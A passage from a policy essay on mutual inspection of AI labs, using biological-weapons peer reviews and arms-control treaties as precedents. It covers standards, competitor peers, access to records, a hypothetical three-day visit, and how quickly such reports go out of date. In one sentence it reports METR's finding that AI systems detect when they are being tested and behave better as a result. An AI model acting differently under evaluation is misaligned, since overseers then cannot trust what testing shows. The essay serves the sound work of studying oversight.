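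Hidden projects are a separate problem, like the undeclared building in the BWC case. The commentary proposes that auditors count the chips made and sold by the few major suppliers, then compare the total with the computing power found in declared projects. Satellite images and electricity records would provide a further check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, gives reasons for caution. Its figure for the size of facility that monitors could detect, equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, comes from a single analysis. The survey also lists active concealment as a subject that needs more study, and it does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It adds that legal and commercial obstacles may hinder verification before technical ones do.

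The US and Chinese governments are far from agreeing to mutual reviews of AI labs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and that a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security was under discussion. Such a system would resemble the hotlines and incident reports from the 2023 workshop, but it would not put inspectors in either country's labs.

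### Verification with less exposure

Whole-lab inspection is difficult partly because inspectors see far more than they need. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, considers a wider range of methods. It draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that another country could check. For example, "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but "this data centre trained no model above an agreed size" might be checkable.

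The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Whole-lab inspection is clearly oversight-based, since it relies on people who can look around and ask questions.

An article for Lawfare describes the basic procedure for a cryptographic proof, in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other side only the result. The other side can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing that data. A lab could in principle use this procedure to show that the training in its records stayed within a limit, without revealing its methods. Someone would still have to establish that the records were complete, because a proof about declared computers does not cover undeclared ones.

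The chips and data centres that AI development needs are a third source of evidence. The chip counts in the AI Frontiers proposal are one example, and they could help to cover what a proof leaves out.

Shih and colleagues are more cautious than the commentary about whether such methods are ready. They describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity, and say workable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already identified verification research as suitable for rivals to work on together. Joint development would help because neither country is likely to trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone.

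### Consent, reciprocity and control of access

| Case | Status | Voluntary? | Reciprocal? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests | Done in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Each company, though the models were already public |
| Government institutes' first joint test | Done in 2024 | Yes | No; they tested another party's model together | Nobody, since anyone could download the model |
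| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Done | Yes | No | Anthropic, for unpublished material |
| Whole-lab inspection | Proposed | For states, until they sign; not for labs | Yes | The agreement, with wide freedom for inspectors |
| Methods in Shih and colleagues | Proposed | Depends on the agreement | Yes, if both countries adopt them | Depends on the method |

METR's reviews are the closest of these to a typical BWC exercise, because outsiders review the host without having to be reviewed in return. The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic were mutual, like the Benelux exercise, but involved direct competitors instead of close allies. The Benelux experts walked through one another's laboratories, while OpenAI and Anthropic examined only each other's products. None of the completed cases let an AI developer or a government see inside a rival's lab.

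## What carries over from biological laboratories to AI labs

A BWC peer-review exercise needs a standard, peers to judge the host against it, access to the site and a report that somebody uses. AI labs could supply a version of each. The standard and the peers would differ most from those in biology, and these differences would cause many of the problems with access and reporting.

### A yardstick that the host writes

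Visitors to a biological laboratory judge it against Article I, a ban that binds their own countries as well as the host. AI has no equivalent ban. The nearest substitute is a lab's safety framework, a published document in which the lab explains how it will assess and limit the most serious risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to implement and publish such a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their frameworks and comply with them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The fines are modest for companies of that size. Morrison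 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The weakness of this standard is that the host wrote it. Visitors can check a promise to test every model for hacking ability before most staff can use it, because the tests and the first use both have dates, but they can do little to check a promise to take "proportionate steps". A lab that expects visitors therefore has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms. Two labs could also both receive clean reports for keeping very different promises. SB 53 requires developers to update their frameworks every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, so visitors and host would have to agree in advance which version applies.

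An AI exercise of this kind would be more like the Benelux exercise, where experts checked declarations against the sites, than like a judgement about compliance with a ban. Checking declarations is useful, although a lab can keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous.

Biology is in one respect a better precedent than other fields of arms control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required. BWC visitors have had some practice at this kind of judgement, because whether the treaty bans an activity depends on its purpose.

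### Peers who are also competitors

The officials and scientists who went to Munich had no commercial stake in the visit, whereas the people best able to understand an AI lab's records mostly work for its competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire such engineers. Peer visits avoid this problem because the labs would lend staff they already employ, but those staff would take whatever they learned back to a competitor.

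METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and tell readers whether findings depended on the missing material.

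If reviewers come from a competing AI developer, redacting their report does not keep sensitive evidence from that competitor, because the reviewers have already seen it. The host lab would probably refuse to show it to them. Reviewers from a competing lab may therefore have the skills to judge the most important evidence but be the people the host is least willing to show it to.

Competition law is a further obstacle. Rivals that exchange prices, release dates or product plans risk breaking it in the United States and the European Union, and an agreement to hold back a product can count as collusion even if the motive is safety. When the labs are in different countries, export rules may also restrict what technical information the visitors can see. The labs could reduce the legal risk by keeping commercial staff out of the visits, agreeing on a written agenda and having lawyers sit in, though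 engineers are likely to be less frank with a lawyer in the room.

### Who inspects whom under arms-control treaties

States have long experience of letting adversaries inspect sensitive sites. For thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

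*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines how common mutual inspection is, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements in the same database.) The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95%, and in 53% of the mechanisms in multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty handled another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside organisation handled the remaining 21%.

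Institutions ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which respond to a suspected violation.

The number of visits needed for every participant to inspect every other grows quickly as more join. Two labs need only two visits, but six labs would need 30 and the BWC's 189 states parties would need 35,532. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Russia's dismissal of the Tbilisi report shows how easily a government can do this when the visitors are an ad hoc group.

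For AI, the figures suggest that an arrangement between two countries or two labs would have plenty of precedents, and that a larger group, or one that expects serious accusations, would do better with an institution. But the figures count every mechanism that states agreed to, regardless of whether it caught violators or was ever used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to call for challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. Thirteen is also a small number, and several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so the 99 are not independent cases. Above all, the parties were states with agreed obligations, which two companies on a voluntary visit do not have.

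The two Uppsala teams drew different lessons from the same data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of labs while preparing an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new treaty organisation that would monitor chips and electricity continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Neither plan follows from the counts alone. A government that oversees a lab acts as its regulator, and the database contains no relationships of that kind.

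### Rooms, records and people

Visitors in Munich learned something from walking through the rooms, because a containment laboratory needs distinctive physical features that visitors can see. A server hall looks much the same whatever it is running, so visitors to an AI lab would depend far more on records, the models themselves and what staff told them.

| Access | What visitors could check | How a host could mislead them |
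|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Whether declared work accounts for the use of the chips | Alter the logs or use undeclared chips |
| Training logs and code | Whether a training run kept to the limits and tests in the framework | Conceal code or move the work to another organisation |
| A model | Whether safeguards work and test results hold up | Provide a different version |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written rules | Coach staff or keep the best-informed away |

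*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these evasions. One is to finish developing a model in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. This is the AI version of the undeclared building, but it is easier to arrange because a lab can copy a model to a rented data centre, whereas a weapons programme that moves has to find another containment laboratory.

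Testing an AI model poses a difficulty that does not arise in biology. AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and they can and do behave better as a result, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Even an entirely honest host could therefore show its visitors a misleadingly well-behaved model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors must first confirm that the declared uses of computing power were what the host claims, then account for all the computing at known data centres, and finally rule out hidden data centres. A visit could help with the first task and make a start on the second, but it cannot find hidden data centres.

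According to the same paper, interviews and whistleblower programmes are the easiest methods to start with because they need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Monitoring devices on or near the chips could eventually show much more, but for now a determined state could probably get round them.

A lab could open its records to reviewers but limit what they can see and copy. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort a company's information into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information covers interviews and incident records, and technical information covers logs, code and test results. Technical information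 gives the best assurance but does the most damage if it leaks. The paper's options for protecting it include giving reviewers different levels of access, limiting how long and how much they read, and using a clean room, a secure space where they can study material but not copy it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest showing inspectors enough to confirm that no forbidden training run is under way, but not what the chips are working on.

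Gomez and colleagues were considering a company's own auditors. A clean room protects a lab's code from a competitor's engineers better than it protects the lab's methods, because the engineers can remember an idea without copying a file.

### A three-day visit, as an illustration

The following visit is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented.

A lab in California invites six people from a Canadian competitor: two engineers, two safety researchers, a security specialist and a lawyer. The Californian lab has promised in its framework to test every large model for hacking ability before staff outside the testing team can use it. Two weeks before the visit, it sends the visitors a declaration that lists its data centres, its large computing jobs over the past 90 days, and the dates of its tests.

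On the morning of day one, the visitors pick a data centre from the list and ask for its computing records. Its 20,000 AI chips could supply 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the declared jobs account for 90% of that. The host attributes the rest to repairs and small experiments. This is plausible, but the gap is equivalent to 2,000 chips running for the full 90 days. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to oversee uses of thousands of chips for several months, so a gap this large is worth pursuing. The visitors ask for the repair records, which account for half of it.

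On day two, the engineers choose five of the 40 declared jobs at random in a clean room and check whether the lab ran the hacking tests before wider use. If the lab had broken its promise in one job, they would have a 12.5% chance of choosing it. Checking 20 jobs would raise the chance to 50%, but they do not have time. Their colleagues interview staff without managers present, and ask who can overrule a failed test and whether anyone has. The host refuses to let the team use its newest unreleased model and offers an older one instead.

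On day three, the visitors write their report alone. The host may strike out trade secrets but not conclusions, and each deletion leaves a visible mark. The visitors report that the lab kept its promise in the five jobs they checked, that they could not account for 5% of the data centre's computing time, and that they did not see the newest model. The host has a month to explain the 5%. In the spring, its staff will visit Canada on the same terms.

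This visit is stricter than the one to Munich because the visitors choose the data centre and the jobs. Its conclusion is still narrow because the logs may be false, the list of data centres may be incomplete, and a hacking test run at the right time may be a poor test.

### How quickly the report ages

AI labs change much faster than microbiology institutes, whose descriptions may stay roughly accurate for years. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks.

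A year contains about 3.3 such doublings, which multiply the horizon roughly tenfold. If the trend holds, visitors who examine a model with a 27-hour horizon, about the best that public models now reach, would return a year later to one with a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were less certain. A 10% error in the 3.6 months would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. But the same tenfold increase can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30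 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is therefore more useful for estimating how soon a report will go out of date than for judging how dangerous a model has become.

Peers would have to visit an AI lab more than three times a year to limit growth between visits to one doubling. BWC states held six peer-review exercises in nine years.

Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways of attacking them keep appearing. Findings about security and monitoring systems stay accurate for longer, and findings about who can stop a release or overrule a safety team stay accurate longest. A yearly visit could reasonably concentrate on the last two kinds. Anyone who wants to know what the newest model can do has to test it when it appears, preferably before the lab's own staff start relying on it.

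### The case for starting voluntarily, and the case against

Supporters of voluntary visits can argue that nobody knows yet how to run a good one. Labs would have to work out how to let a rival read a training log, what a lawyer may delete and what to do when records are inconsistent. It is better to discover that a procedure fails while little depends on it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including voluntary ones by companies, and for specialists to try to defeat the proposed methods. Visits would also introduce engineers to their counterparts abroad, so they would know whom to call when a model does something alarming.

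The first danger is false assurance. As the earlier worked example showed, a clean report means little when the host controls access, but a company would still have a strong incentive to show it to customers and legislators. Visits could also delay binding rules or independent audits, because opponents could say the industry was already checking itself.

Audit requirements have proved easy to drop even without that argument. A California Assembly committee's version of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. MultiState reports that New York also removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

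Delay does more harm in AI than it did for the BWC, because the models change so fast. The need for practice justifies a trial of a year or two, but it's a poor reason for an open-ended series of visits with no planned outcome.

### The external auditors due by 31 December

In the United States, companies have already chosen a different route. In September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines. Each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for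 external auditor*). They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. However, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

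An auditor with no AI models of its own can see material that a lab would never show a competitor. It can also stay for months, return for each new model and apply the same method at several companies. But an auditor paid by the host may want its contract renewed, which gives it a reason to be lenient that peers, who receive no fee, don't have. Peers would also be more useful across borders, since an auditor hired by an American company is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government much, and a visit by Chinese engineers might reassure it more.

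Mutual visits also give each lab some leverage that an auditor lacks, because a lab that restricts its visitors' access can expect the same restrictions when its own staff visit the other lab. But two labs that both prefer to reveal little could just as easily agree to inspect each other leniently.
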